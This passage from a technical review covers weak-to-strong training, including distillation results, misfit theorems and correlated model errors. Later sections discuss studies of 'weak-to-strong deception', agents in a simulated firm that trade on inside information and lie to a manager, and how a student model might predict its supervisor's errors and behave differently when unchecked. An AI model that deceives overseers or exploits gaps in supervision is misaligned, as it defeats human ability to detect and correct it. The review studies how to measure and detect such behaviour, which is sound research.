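For Qwen3-1.7B, the transfer took about 4 hours on 8 processors. Feng and colleagues compare this with another project that needed at least a week on 32 processors to reach a similar score by direct reinforcement learning. The 4 hours exclude the small model's own reinforcement learning, which takes additional time unless someone has already done it.

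Feng and colleagues ran 1,500 steps of reinforcement learning on R1-Distill-1.5B, which took about 160 hours on 32 processors, compared with 320 hours for the 7B model. Transferring the resulting shift to the 7B model gave better results than training that model directly for the same number of steps, and the two stages together took roughly half the compute. The shift after only 300 steps was weaker.

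Bao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling properties of same-family on-policy distillation*, reach a less favourable conclusion. They trained Qwen2.5 models with between 0.5 and 14 billion parameters on school and competition mathematics, and ran direct reinforcement learning for its full 580 updates at every size. Training on the shift reached a higher peak than plain imitation in 12 of 17 pairs, including nine of the ten in which the teacher was smaller. But direct reinforcement learning beat every student trained with a weaker teacher. With a 0.5-billion-parameter teacher that scored 39.8%, the 14-billion-parameter student reached 77.7% by imitation and 79.9% by training on the shift, compared with about 87% by direct reinforcement learning. Training on the shift therefore seems to provide part of the improvement with little compute, especially when one small run can serve several larger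 models.

Imitation did better in these experiments than with R1-Distill-7B, perhaps partly because Bao and colleagues compare the highest test score during training, and accuracy with the smallest teachers fell after that peak.

Bao and colleagues also found that a teacher's score is a poor guide to how much it improves a student. A 7-billion-parameter student reached 77.5% by imitating a 1.5-billion-parameter teacher that scored 63.6%, but only 73.8% by imitating a 3-billion-parameter teacher that scored 66.0%. They conclude that smaller teachers transfer better at equal scores. But the smaller teacher had also completed ten times as many reinforcement learning updates, so how much training had changed it may matter more than its size.

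Passing the skill up through models of intermediate size did not help here, although it did in the chess experiments of Burns and colleagues. A chain from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters ended at 76.8%, slightly below the 77.7% from imitating the smallest teacher directly. Having the large model write its own answers helped most. When Bao and colleagues first trained the 14B student on text written by the 0.5B teacher, its later peak was 19.4 points lower.

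### Which shifts transfer

In *Rethinking Relative Policy Differences Transfer of On-Policy Distillation*, Wu, Fu and colleagues (2026) allow the shift to come from any two models, even if one was not derived from the other. In the main tests, their target model, Qwen3-8B, initially averaged 18.4% on eight sets of competition problems. The table shows, in percentage points, how much better the second model in each pair was than the first and how much the target gained from their difference.

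| Pair supplying the difference | Gap within the pair | Gain in Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B before and after reinforcement learning | 16.2 | 9.8 |
| Qwen3-4B before and after reinforcement learning | 26.9 | 26.8 |
| Qwen3-4B before and after fine-tuning on examples | 18.2 | 18.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B | 8.9 | 3.4 |
| Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B | 0.6 | −1.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B | 16.6 | 8.2 |

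Wu and colleagues conclude that differences produced by training on a task transfer well, while differences in size alone transfer weakly or not at all. The evidence about size is weaker than this conclusion suggests. Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B scored almost the same, so there was little improvement to transfer. The difference between Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B transferred 38% of its gap, compared with 60% for the trained Qwen3-1.7B. In the last row, the better model is the target itself, so Qwen3-8B gained 8.2 points from exaggerating its own differences from an older model.

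Results also depend on the target model. Shifts between Qwen3 models changed the scores of three older Qwen2.5 models by between −2.5 and +2.7 points. In one failed run, accuracy rose on the training problems but stayed near zero on new ones. Wu and colleagues then kept the trained Qwen3-4B but subtracted the scores of Qwen2.5-3B instead of a Qwen3 model's. This raised the three targets by 2.3 to 6.7 points, though none reached 10%. The initial gap between the models' probabilities did not predict success, and shifts from several Qwen2.5-based models worked well on Qwen3-8B. A developer would therefore have to try each combination to find out whether it works.

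### When the signal rises but the answers get worse

The shift is a reliable reward only on text where the small models' probabilities are informative. Feng and colleagues explain that if the penalty is too weak, the large model can drift towards text to which both small models assign very low probability, where the ratio of their probabilities is mostly noise. If the penalty is too strong, the large model can't follow the shift at all. The best fixed penalty differed between pairs, and a higher average reward sometimes went with lower accuracy.

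Long answers cause similar problems because the small models become less reliable as the text moves further from what they would write. After 40 training steps on answers of about 2,000 tokens, Qwen3-1.7B averaged 48.8% on the two AIME tests. With answers of 6,000 tokens, it moved further in the direction of the shift but scored 45.6%. Cutting the training answers short lost little, because training on short answers still changed the model's behaviour much later in long ones.

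Bao and colleagues saw the same separation in plain imitation. Wherever accuracy fell late in training, the teacher's signal kept rising.

*Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (Cui, Yan and colleagues, October 2026) examined an extreme case. Qwen3-1.7B-Base learned to imitate the larger Qwen3-4B, and the training loss leveled off as smoothly as in a successful run. By the end, 99.4% of the student's answers hit the 8,192-token limit and 38% were severely repetitive. Only 2.1% of the teacher's answers hit the limit, and none were severely repetitive. The student's accuracy on three years of AIME problems rose from 0.2% to 5.4%, so a developer who watched only loss and accuracy might have missed the problem.

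When Cui and colleagues ranked the untrained student's answers by the teacher's signal, the highest-ranked tenth contained the most overlong and repetitive text, so the cause was visible before training began. Repetitive text probably ranked highly because the next token is easy to predict once a text has begun to repeat itself, and the teacher therefore gives it a high probability. This means a model that writes well can still be a poor judge of another model's text.

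Leaving out answers that reached the length limit raised average accuracy on four tests from 10.2% to 13.2%, even though only about a tenth of the answers remained. Starting from a student already trained on good examples avoided the collapse and reached 16.4%. With larger teachers of 8 and 30 billion parameters, leaving out the overlong answers raised accuracy by 0.5 and 2.6 points, respectively.

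This teacher was larger than its student, and the student imitated it in full. Nobody appears to have run the same test with the shift between two copies of a small model. Subtracting one copy from the other might cancel a bias towards repetition that both share.

Cui and colleagues also tested whether successful imitation lets a student solve new problems. In one run, accuracy rose from 20.9% to 37.1%. They then gave the untrained student up to 1,024 attempts at the problems that only the trained one seemed to solve, and checked the solutions by hand. They found none that only the trained student could solve. Training had made the model's correct answers more frequent without visibly extending the range of problems it could solve.

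### Writing training text with two small models

*Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2026), first released in October 2025, uses the same difference to produce training text. Two small copies, one from before and one from after training on preferences, write the answers together. They choose each token by the score

$$\log \pi^{S}_{\text{after}}(v) - \gamma \log \pi^{S}_{\text{before}}(v)$$

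considering only tokens that are reasonably likely after training. At $\gamma = 0$ this is ordinary text from the trained small model. Suppose training left one token's probability at 0.5 and raised another's from 0.1 to 0.4. Ordinary sampling still favours the first, but at $\gamma = 0.5$ the second gets 64% of the probability. Values between 0.5 and 0.7 worked best.

The large model first trains on these answers. It then writes its own, and a second round of training teaches it to prefer the small models' answers. The table shows average win rates, in percent, on two tests of following general instructions, with 3-billion-parameter models as the source.

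| Large model | Untrained | Ordinary text from small model | Contrastive text | Contrastive text, then preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 35.2 | 35.9 | 48.0 | 52.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 26.5 | 27.2 | 36.7 | 41.6 |

Ordinary text from the same small models brought almost no improvement, so the contrast matters. Average scores on knowledge and mathematics tests hardly changed. However, the second round assumes that the large model's own answer is always the worse one, which is risky. That may be reasonable for style and helpfulness when the models are close in size, but on a hard problem the large model's answer would often be better. Gains were already smaller when the source model had 1.5 billion parameters than when it had 7 billion.

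### Transferring honesty to larger models

Imitating a small teacher in full can still work when the teacher is better at the behaviour being taught. *When Agents Collude* (Onyame, Zhou and colleagues, October 2026) tested this on deception among agents. In a simulated investment firm, a model receives inside information about a merger, decides whether to trade and reports to a manager, who then asks about it directly. Sometimes a team of three agents shares the work.

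PACT fine-tunes the smallest model in each family on general examples of honesty, none of them about trading. The other models first train on the same examples, then write their own answers to new honesty prompts and learn to match the small teacher's probabilities. The figures are the percentage of all runs in which the agent traded on the information and kept lying about it when questioned.

| Setting | Untrained | Honesty examples only | With PACT |
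|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 31 | 16 | 6 |
| Team of three | 62 | 30 | 15 |

PACT lowered this rate for all seven models, including three with 70 billion parameters whose teachers had 8 billion. The average also includes three students that were the same size as their teachers. The seventh model had 27 billion parameters. The paper's abstract reports a fall from 80% to 3%, but only for teams that had ethical instructions and whose firm was under threat. Across all instructions, teams under that threat still lied persistently in 28% of runs.

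PACT also uses honesty prompts that the comparison model never saw. Onyame and colleagues do not report fine-tuning on ordinary answers to those extra prompts, which would show how much the small teacher contributes. Scores on three tests of knowledge and reasoning stayed close to the original models', falling by at most 3.2 points.

### Letting a reference model choose the data

A small model can have a much lighter influence by deciding which real examples count most in training. Wei, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Model Steering*, use their title's phrase for this approach, which has nothing to do with steering vectors. It relies on the excess loss of an example $z$, the loss of the target model minus that of an already trained reference model:

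$$\ell(\theta_{\text{target}}, z) - \ell(\theta_{\text{ref}}, z)$$

Suppose the target's losses on three examples are 0.2, 3.0 and 5.0, and the reference's are 0.1, 1.0 and 4.9. The target has already learned the first example, and the third is probably noise, since neither model can predict it. Choosing the example with the highest ordinary loss would select the third. Subtracting the reference's losses from the target's gives excess losses of 0.1, 2.0 and 0.1, so choosing by excess loss would select the second, which the target hasn't learned yet but apparently can learn.

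For a language model, the excess loss on a token is the reference model's log-probability minus the target model's. Plain on-policy distillation uses this difference as a reward, while data selection uses it only to weight text from a dataset. A poor reference model can waste training on unhelpful examples, but it doesn't add wrong answers to them.

Two earlier methods brought the idea to language models. DoReMi (2023) used small models to set the proportions of different sources in a larger model's training data, and Rho-1 (2024) used excess loss to choose which tokens to train on. Wei and colleagues replace such cut-offs with weights. The weight of example $i$ is

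$$p_i = \frac{\exp(\text{excess}_i/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(\text{excess}_j/\tau)}$$

At $\tau = 1$, the three examples above get weights of 0.12, 0.77 and 0.12. Wei and colleagues also prove a bound on the target's error that is smaller when the excess loss varies less between examples. In their measurements, subtracting the reference's loss cut this variance by about 40%.

The method, DRRho-CLIP, was tested on models that match pictures with captions. The reference was an OpenAI model that scored 63.3% on ImageNet, a standard test of recognising objects. The target, which divides pictures more finely and takes more computation, scored 67.4% without a reference and 68.8% with one. The weaker reference therefore helped the stronger target, but only by 1.5 points on ImageNet and by 0.5 points on average across 38 tests. The reference was weaker even though OpenAI had trained it on ten times as many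 samples as were used to train the target.

Much stronger references added almost nothing. The target reached 69.2% with a reference that scored 76.2%, and 68.7% with one that scored 81.4%. JEST, an earlier selection method, scored below 58% with every reference, much worse than training without a reference, so how the target uses the excess loss matters more than how good the reference is. The clearest benefit was that the target needed less data. In smaller experiments, it did about as well with half the training pairs as ordinary training did with all of them.

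### Whether choices made with small models hold at larger scale

Developers often use small models more simply, by training one on each candidate dataset and picking the dataset that gives the best result. In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested how well this works with 23 datasets. They compared dataset rankings from models with 70 to 125 million parameters with rankings from models with up to 1 billion parameters, whose training settings they tuned for each dataset.

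With standard settings, the rank correlation was below 0.75 (1 would mean the same order). The best choice could even change when a single small model trained slightly faster. Wang and colleagues explain this with an approximation for one training step, in which $\eta$ is the learning rate, or step size:

$$\Delta \ell_{\text{val}} \approx -\eta\, (g_{\text{val}} \cdot g) + \frac{\eta^2}{2}\, g^\top H g$$

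Here $g$ is the gradient on the training data, $g_{\text{val}}$ is the gradient on the test data, and $H$ measures how the test loss curves. The first term reflects how closely the dataset matches the test data, and the second grows faster with the step size $\eta$. Suppose $g_{\text{val}} \cdot g$ is 1.0 for dataset A and 0.8 for dataset B, while $g^\top H g$ is 20 for A and 4 for B. At $\eta = 0.01$, A lowers the loss by 0.009 and B by 0.0078. At $\eta = 0.1$, A doesn't lower the loss, and B lowers it by 0.06.

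The proposed remedy is to train the small models with a learning rate 10 to 100 times lower than usual. The small models then learn less, but the rank correlation rose above 0.92 for all three types of small model. The experiments took more than 20,000 training runs and give strong evidence within the range tested. However, the largest target had only 1 billion parameters, far fewer than the models for which companies make such choices. The experiments also covered only pretraining with a single pass through the data, so they don't show whether the same rankings would hold for fine-tuning.

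## When the small supervisor's errors are corrected and when they are copied

A student trained on a small model's labels often ends up more accurate than its supervisor, even though nothing directly marks which labels are wrong. Since 2024, several groups have tried to prove when this must happen. Their proofs differ in detail, but in each, the student improves because something keeps it from fitting the supervisor's errors as well as it fits the correct labels.

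### The misfit theorem

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied models that predict a number, such as the solubility of a molecule. Let $f^{*}$ be the true values, $f_w$ the supervisor's predictions and $f_{sw}$ the predictions of a student trained on the supervisor's. A model's error is its average squared difference from the truth, and the misfit is the average squared difference between the trained student and its supervisor. The theorem is

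$$\mathbb{E}\left[(f_{sw} - f^{*})^2\right] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\left[(f_w - f^{*})^2\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[(f_{sw} - f_w)^2\right]$$

so the student's error is at most the supervisor's error minus the misfit. It has three conditions. The set of functions the student can learn must be convex, which means that any weighted average of two functions in the set is also in the set. The truth must be in the set. And training must find the function in the set that is closest to the supervisor's, as it would with unlimited data.

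The proof is geometric. Each function is treated as a point, and the distance between two points is the root of the average squared difference between the functions. Training moves the student to the point in its set nearest to the supervisor. Because the set is convex and contains the truth, the straight line from the student to the truth lies entirely inside it. If that line made an angle of less than 90 degrees with the direction to the supervisor, a small step along it would bring the student closer to the supervisor, which is impossible because the student is already at the nearest point. The angle is therefore at least 90 degrees, so by Pythagoras the squared distance from the supervisor to the truth is at least the sum of the squares of the other two sides, which are the student's error and the misfit.

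Suppose two molecules both have a true solubility of 0.5, and the student's features do not distinguish them, so it must predict the same number for both. The supervisor predicts 0.9 and 0.3, and the student fits these best by predicting 0.6 for both. The supervisor's mean squared error is 0.10, the student's is 0.01, and the mean squared misfit between their predictions is 0.09. A student that could predict a different number for each molecule would copy 0.9 and 0.3 exactly, so the misfit would be zero and its error would equal the supervisor's.

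If the supervisor's error is 0.20 and the misfit is 0.05, the theorem limits the student's error to 0.15. Without the three conditions, only the triangle inequality is left, and it allows an error of up to

$$\left(\sqrt{0.20} + \sqrt{0.05}\right)^2 = 0.45$$

Osooli, Batool and colleagues (2026) use this weaker bound in *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment* because the bound requires no assumptions about the student. Greater misfit, meaning more disagreement between the student and its supervisor, lowers the first bound but raises the second, so a developer who measures only misfit can't tell whether the disagreement is good or bad.

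### How well the theorem survives real data

Small departures from the conditions matter. Suppose the best function the student could learn has an error of 0.01 instead of zero. If the possible students form a linear space, as they do when training adjusts only the last layer, the same geometry gives a bound of

$$0.20 - \left(\sqrt{0.05} - \sqrt{0.01}\right)^2 + 0.01 \approx 0.195$$

which is barely below the supervisor's error. Charikar and colleagues prove a more general version that allows for an unreachable truth and a limited number of labels, with extra terms that shrink as these problems do.

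They tested the theory on three datasets of molecular properties. The student was a 12-layer transformer pretrained on molecules, and only its new last layer was trained. Each of eight much smaller transformers was used in turn as the supervisor. They report that the gain in accuracy closely followed the misfit. But their published averages show the student's error above the simple bound for all eight supervisors on all three datasets, so the misfit was larger than the gain every time. On one dataset the bound was negative for four supervisors, although a squared error cannot be negative.

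The difference between the supervisor's error and the misfit was more useful for choosing among supervisors. On two of the three datasets, the supervisor with the smallest difference produced the best student. On the third, its student had an error of 5.0, compared with 3.8 for the best student. Calculating the difference requires the supervisor's true error, so someone still has to supply correct values for a sample.

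In simulations, Charikar and colleagues also swapped the two models, so that the one with the better internal representation labelled data for the other. The misfit then matched the student's loss of accuracy instead of its gain. Size alone does not determine which model should supervise the other. With little pretraining data, a 2-layer network learned better features than an 8-layer one, so the larger network was in effect the weak model.

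The original theorem assumes squared error and a convex set of possible students. Language models don't fit these assumptions because developers train them with cross-entropy, and because fine-tuning usually changes weights throughout the network, which makes the set non-convex. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the result to cross-entropy. It also replaces the convexity condition by considering weighted mixtures of several strong models, which adds an error term that shrinks to zero as the number of models grows. Developers normally train one student, so this version does not describe ordinary practice either.

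### When correct neighbours outweigh wrong ones

For classification, *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) explains which errors a student will fail to fit, a question the misfit theorem does not answer. The paper defines a neighbourhood for each example, such as the set of its fluent paraphrases, and considers students that usually give neighbours the same label. If a wrongly labelled example has many correctly labelled neighbours, such a student can't copy the error without also getting some of those neighbours wrong.

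Within one true class, a number $c$ measures how well the correctly labelled examples are connected to the wrongly labelled ones. If some student could get a large enough set of the correctly labelled examples right, and that set is a share $u$ of them, its neighbours must include more than a share $cu$ of the wrongly labelled examples. For example, if $c$ is 0.85 and a student is right on 90% of the correctly labelled examples and always gives the neighbours of those it gets right the same label, it must also be right on more than 76% of the wrongly labelled ones.

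Lang and colleagues tested this on film reviews with a very crude supervisor. It labels a review positive if "incredible" appears more often than "horrible", negative if the reverse is true, and otherwise gives no label. A student that only counts words can fit this rule perfectly by putting all its weight on those two words, and it then learns nothing else. They instead trained a linear classifier on features from SentenceBERT, a network that represents sentences by their meaning. The table shows error rates on the reviews that the rule labelled. The student's figure is from the worst of five training runs.

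| True class | Estimated $c$ | Supervisor's error | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 0.85 | 11% | 4% |
| Positive | 0.50 | 33% | 35% |

The student corrected most of the supervisor's errors on negative reviews but made no net improvement on positive ones, where the supervisor was wrong more often and the two groups were less well connected. The student had no labels for reviews with neither word or equal counts of both, but its error rates on them were 16% and 29%, well below chance. The estimates of $c$ are rough, because finding the worst-connected set exactly is intractable and a language model had to write the neighbours. The theory also assumes that the student treats neighbours alike, which is much of what a good representation provides.

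### Random errors and errors that follow a rule

Two supervisors with the same accuracy can therefore have very different effects. Suppose each labels 100 positive reviews and gets 20 wrong. One makes its errors at random, and the other labels every understated review as negative.

| Positive reviews | Number | Wrong labels, random errors | Wrong labels, rule-based errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain praise ("a wonderful film") | 80 | 16 | 0 |
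| Understatement ("not bad at all") | 20 | 4 | 20 |

A student that learns the most common label for each kind of review gets all 100 right after training on the random errors, because the correct label has a four-to-one majority in both groups. After training on the rule-based errors, it gets the 80 plain reviews right but copies all 20 mistakes, because no label contradicts the rule. But if the student represents both kinds of review similarly, as praise for a film, the 80 positive labels outweigh the 20 negative ones and it can again get every review right. The student's existing representation can therefore correct a systematic error, provided that the student does not learn to separate the affected examples from the rest.

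When the supervisor's errors follow a rule that the student can learn, they produce no misfit, so the misfit theorem doesn't guarantee a gain. Random errors produce misfit unless the student memorises individual reviews. A student with enough capacity and training time can memorise them and copy the random errors too.

### What pre-training adds, and where improvement stops

In *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (May 2026), Yao, Wang and colleagues analysed how a student's starting point affects what it can learn from imperfect labels. In their model, the correct answer depends on a single direction in the data, $v_{*}$, which the student has to find. Pre-training on unlabelled data gives the student a starting direction that already roughly agrees with $v_{*}$. Without pre-training, the student starts in a random direction, which in 10,000 dimensions is typically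 within about one degree of a right angle to $v_{*}$. They show that such a student learns essentially nothing, even from true labels, when the task is hard and the number of examples grows only in proportion to the number of dimensions.

Close enough to the correct direction, training on the supervisor's labels does pull the student towards it. If $D$ is the student's distance from $v_{*}$, the strength of the pull is at least

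$$\mu D^2 - \phi D$$

where $\mu$ describes how sharply the true loss curves and $\phi$ limits how far the supervisor's labels distort the direction of each training step. The expression is positive only while $D$ is greater than $\phi/\mu$. With $\mu = 0.5$ and $\phi = 0.02$, the student improves until it is about 0.04 away, and further training can't be relied on to bring it closer. A better supervisor lowers that plateau. More labels from the same supervisor do not.

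The guarantee covers only starting directions within 0.6 to 6.1 degrees of the correct one, depending on the type of network, though in simulations the student could start up to about 50 degrees away. It also assumes that the data follow a bell curve with one dominant direction and that each training example is new, conditions that are far from those of language. Yao and colleagues therefore tested hundreds of partly trained versions of the Pythia and OLMo language models. Students from early in pre-training failed to surpass their supervisors. The ability to do so appeared fairly abruptly later, as concepts emerged as straight-line directions in the hidden states.

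*From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) describes how a student can learn something its supervisor cannot represent. For example, a supervisor might recognise a dog by its face but not by its tail. It correctly labels pictures that show both, and the student can learn about tails from those pictures. The student can then correct the supervisor's guesses on pictures that show only a tail. The proof concerns small image-style networks and requires enough examples with both features. With plentiful data, the student reached almost no error while it still disagreed with some of the supervisor's labels. When training continued until the student fitted every label, its error rose close to the supervisor's. Burns and colleagues saw accuracy similarly rise and then fall in students much larger than their supervisors.

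All of these accounts give the student some advantage, but *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Zeinalpour and Najafi, September 2026) proves that it does not need one. The student in this paper has the same features as its supervisor, uses the same training rule and trains until it fits the labels perfectly. It still outperforms the supervisor if the number of labels, $m$, falls within a certain range. A linear student can use only $m$ dimensions of what it might have learned, so it can't reproduce the supervisor completely. With too few labels it misses most of the useful signal, and with too many it also recovers the supervisor's noise. For some kinds of data, the student does better than the supervisor in two separate ranges of $m$ and worse in the range between them.

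When the student has more features than the supervisor, the scarcer resource, labels or features, determines how much of the supervisor's error the student filters out. Adding labels helps when features are scarce but eventually hurts when labels are scarce. These results cover only linear models and networks with random, fixed features. But Zeinalpour and Najafi point to a 2025 study of language models by Busbridge and colleagues, in which more labelled examples eventually removed the student's advantage even though a large gap in capacity remained.

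This literature gives developers reason not to train the student until it fully agrees with its supervisor. But they can't use it to decide when to stop, because the thresholds depend on quantities, such as the supervisor's noise, that nobody can measure without true answers.

### Confident errors in the supervisor's blind spots

Average accuracy can hide where the student's remaining errors fall. If they fall on questions that the supervisor can't judge, the supervisor will not notice them. Yang, Shen and colleagues (2024) called this weak-to-strong deception in *Super(ficial)-alignment*. They used a weaker model's labels to train students to recognise harmless replies, and added a second objective that conflicted with the first. In one version, the second objective rewarded the student for preferring harmful replies whenever the student already leaned that way. In another, it trained the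 student on examples of helpfulness.

The researchers then compared each student with one trained without the conflict and identified the examples it got wrong only because of the conflict. The deception score is the share of those examples that the strong model knew and the weak model did not. A model "knows" an example if, after training on true labels, it assigns the correct preference a confidence above 0.75. Errors of this kind appeared in almost all the experiments, which used GPT-2, OPT, Mistral and Llama 3 models. The score rose as the gap between the two models widened, and adding an intermediate model between them reduced it somewhat.

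Part of the rise could be arithmetic, because a wider gap between the models means more examples that only the strong model knows. If those examples make up 10% of the test for one pair of models and 40% for another, errors spread evenly over the test would give deception scores of 10% and 40%.

The word "deception" also implies more than this study or its successor measured. The scores count confident errors in certain cases, which is not evidence that a student intended to mislead anyone. The researchers supplied the conflicting objective, and a student can satisfy it without representing its supervisor.

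Osooli and colleagues, in work from April 2026, did away with the conflicting objective. Their confidence score compares the average log-probability per token that a model gives to the reply people preferred, $a^1$, and to the one they rejected, $a^2$:

$$C = \text{Sigmoid}\left(\ell(a^1) - \ell(a^2)\right)$$

A score below 0.5 means that the model favours the wrong reply. Blind-spot deception is the share of the student's errors in which the student's score is below 0.25 and the supervisor's is between 0.25 and 0.75. A score below 0.25 means that the student gives the rejected reply's tokens, on average, more than three times the probability it gives the preferred reply's.

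The supervisors learned from human preferences, and the students learned from the supervisors' labels. Each was trained either by fine-tuning on the preferred replies or by reinforcement learning, giving four combinations. The table shows the variance of the student's confidence and the blind-spot share of its errors on two preference datasets, PKU-SafeRLHF and HH-RLHF.

| Supervisor → student | PKU: variance | PKU: blind-spot share | HH: variance | HH: blind-spot share |
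|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning → fine-tuning | 0.014 | 0.2% | 0.025 | 2.3% |
| Fine-tuning → reinforcement learning | 0.016 | 1.9% | 0.041 | 16.2% |
| Reinforcement learning → fine-tuning | 0.014 | 0.6% | 0.025 | 4.0% |
| Reinforcement learning → reinforcement learning | 0.088 | 45.7% | 0.050 | 7.3% |

Across the eight results, the rank correlation between variance and blind-spot share was 0.93, or 0.89 without the most extreme case. Osooli and colleagues suggest using variance as an early warning but call the evidence exploratory.

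The correlation is partly built into the measures. A student whose confidence always stays close to 0.5 can't score below 0.25, however many errors it makes. A variance of 0.014 is a standard deviation of 0.12, so if scores centre near 0.5, a confident error is more than two standard deviations away, compared with less than one at a variance of 0.088. Variance may therefore mainly indicate that the student can make confident errors of any kind.

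The supervisor's training also matters. On HH-RLHF, the student with the largest blind-spot share learned from a fine-tuned supervisor, although the student of the reinforcement-learning supervisor had a higher variance. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the order was reversed. We can't tell which order is typical from two datasets and only Llama models. Because the blind-spot share is a fraction of a student's errors, it can be high even when the student makes very few.

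### Models that make the same mistakes

A supervisor is most useful when it is right where the student is wrong. Suppose each gets 10 of 100 questions wrong. If their errors are independent, the supervisor will on average be right on nine of the ten questions the student misses. If they make the same mistake on six questions, the supervisor can correct at most four of the student's errors.

Measuring this requires some care, because two accurate models agree on most questions simply by being right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, subtract the agreement that chance would produce:

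$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Two models with 90% accuracy on two-choice questions would agree 82% of the time if their errors were independent. If they agree 91% of the time, $\kappa$ is 0.5. The full measure also uses the probabilities the models give to each option.

Goel and colleagues trained students of 7 to 9 billion parameters on labels from supervisors of 1 to 3 billion, using 12 pairs of models and 15 language tasks. Students improved more when they were initially less similar to their supervisors, with a correlation of −0.85 between similarity and improvement. Most of this correlation reflects the difference in accuracy between the models, since it falls to −0.35 after controlling for that difference. The remaining correlation is moderate and doesn't establish causation, because nobody has yet made a supervisor less similar to its student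 while keeping its ability the same.

Goel and colleagues also compared the students with copies trained on true labels. Where the supervisor was wrong and the copy was right, the student was right 71.9% of the time. Where the supervisor was right and the copy was wrong, the student was right 42.2% of the time, which they attribute to knowledge passed on by the supervisor. Some of that 42.2% may come from ordinary variation between training runs. A second copy trained on true labels would also answer correctly in some cases the first got wrong, and comparing the two would show how many.

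More accurate models appear to make more similar mistakes. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and found more similar mistakes in the more accurate groups, counting only pairs from different developers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reached the same conclusion with a simpler measure, how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. The average was 60% among 71 models on one leaderboard, compared with 33% for random choices, and 42% among 349 models on another, compared with 13%. Sharing a developer and sharing a base architecture each raised the rate by about 7 points on the second leaderboard, but more accurate models agreed more even after accounting for both.

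Some of this trend may come from the questions. An accurate model fails mainly on questions with a tempting wrong option or a mistake in the answer key, and other accurate models will fail on those too. Goel and colleagues found that models were only slightly more similar on harder questions, which suggests that difficulty is not the main cause.

Newer studies also find strong overlap, though each has some other possible explanation.

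- *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, against 0.1 to 0.3 typically reported for people. An unexpected event makes every forecaster wrong at once, so part of any such correlation comes from the events.
- *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of questions. Including weaker models in the vote may account for some of the shortfall.
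- *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) had 15 small models estimate quantities. Errors correlated at 0.83 across pairs, or about 0.65 with measures less sensitive to extreme values. Suspected mistakes in the answer key explained little of this, and models from the same family were not clearly more alike than others.

The last result suggests that choosing a supervisor from another developer may not make its errors independent of the student's. However, these studies mostly compare models of roughly similar ability, and a much smaller supervisor will still make many mistakes that its student does not. The trend matters more as supervisors improve.

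Shared mistakes weaken supervision in training because what the student has already learned agrees with the wrong label and so cannot correct it. They also distort evaluation. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models. The grading model overrated less accurate models because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own, and it underrated more accurate models because it rejected their right answers to questions it had got wrong. In Goel and colleagues' tests, Qwen2.5 72B judged 71% of Qwen2.5 7B's answers correct and 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's, although the Llama model was more accurate.

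### A student that predicts its supervisor

So far the student has copied errors because they were easy to learn or because it shared them. A more capable student might instead learn to predict its supervisor's answers, including the errors, and give those answers itself. If it could also identify which answers the supervisor is unable to check, it could behave well on those that get checked and differently on the rest.

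Training on a supervisor's labels gives some reason to expect the student to copy the supervisor's errors. If the supervisor is right 80% of the time, a student that always answers correctly matches 80% of the labels, while one that predicts the supervisor's answers can match all of them, so the training loss favours predicting the supervisor. In the networks that Oh and colleagues studied, the supervisor's errors returned after enough training on the labels. A more capable student should also be better at predicting the supervisor's answers.

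The student has to learn the supervisor's errors from a limited number of labels, while pre-training may already have given it a good representation of the truth. Stopping training early or using fewer labels makes copying the errors harder. Larger students copied fewer errors in the experiments of Burns and colleagues, but models trained on human writing may imitate people more readily than they imitate small models.

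The second step, exploiting errors, requires more than fitting labels. The student would need an objective that conflicts with its supervisor's and a way to recognise cases that nobody will check. Yang and colleagues supplied a conflicting objective and found some confident errors where the supervisor lacked knowledge. Such errors could plausibly arise without any intent on the student's part, because unreliable labels do little to counteract a reward that conflicts with them. The result does not show that a student would seek out cases where its supervisor is unreliable.

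The theorems also do not settle whether a student exploits its supervisor's inability to judge some answers. They treat the supervisor as a fixed source of labels and measure the student's error on the same kind of inputs it trained on. A student that fits the labels on familiar inputs and behaves differently on others could satisfy every condition of the misfit theorem. To detect such a student, researchers would need questions that the supervisor can't judge but whose answers they know by other means. They would also have to vary whether the student has any sign that someone will check its answer. If the student made more errors on equally difficult questions when it had no such sign, that would be evidence of exploitation. None of the experiments described here included that comparison.
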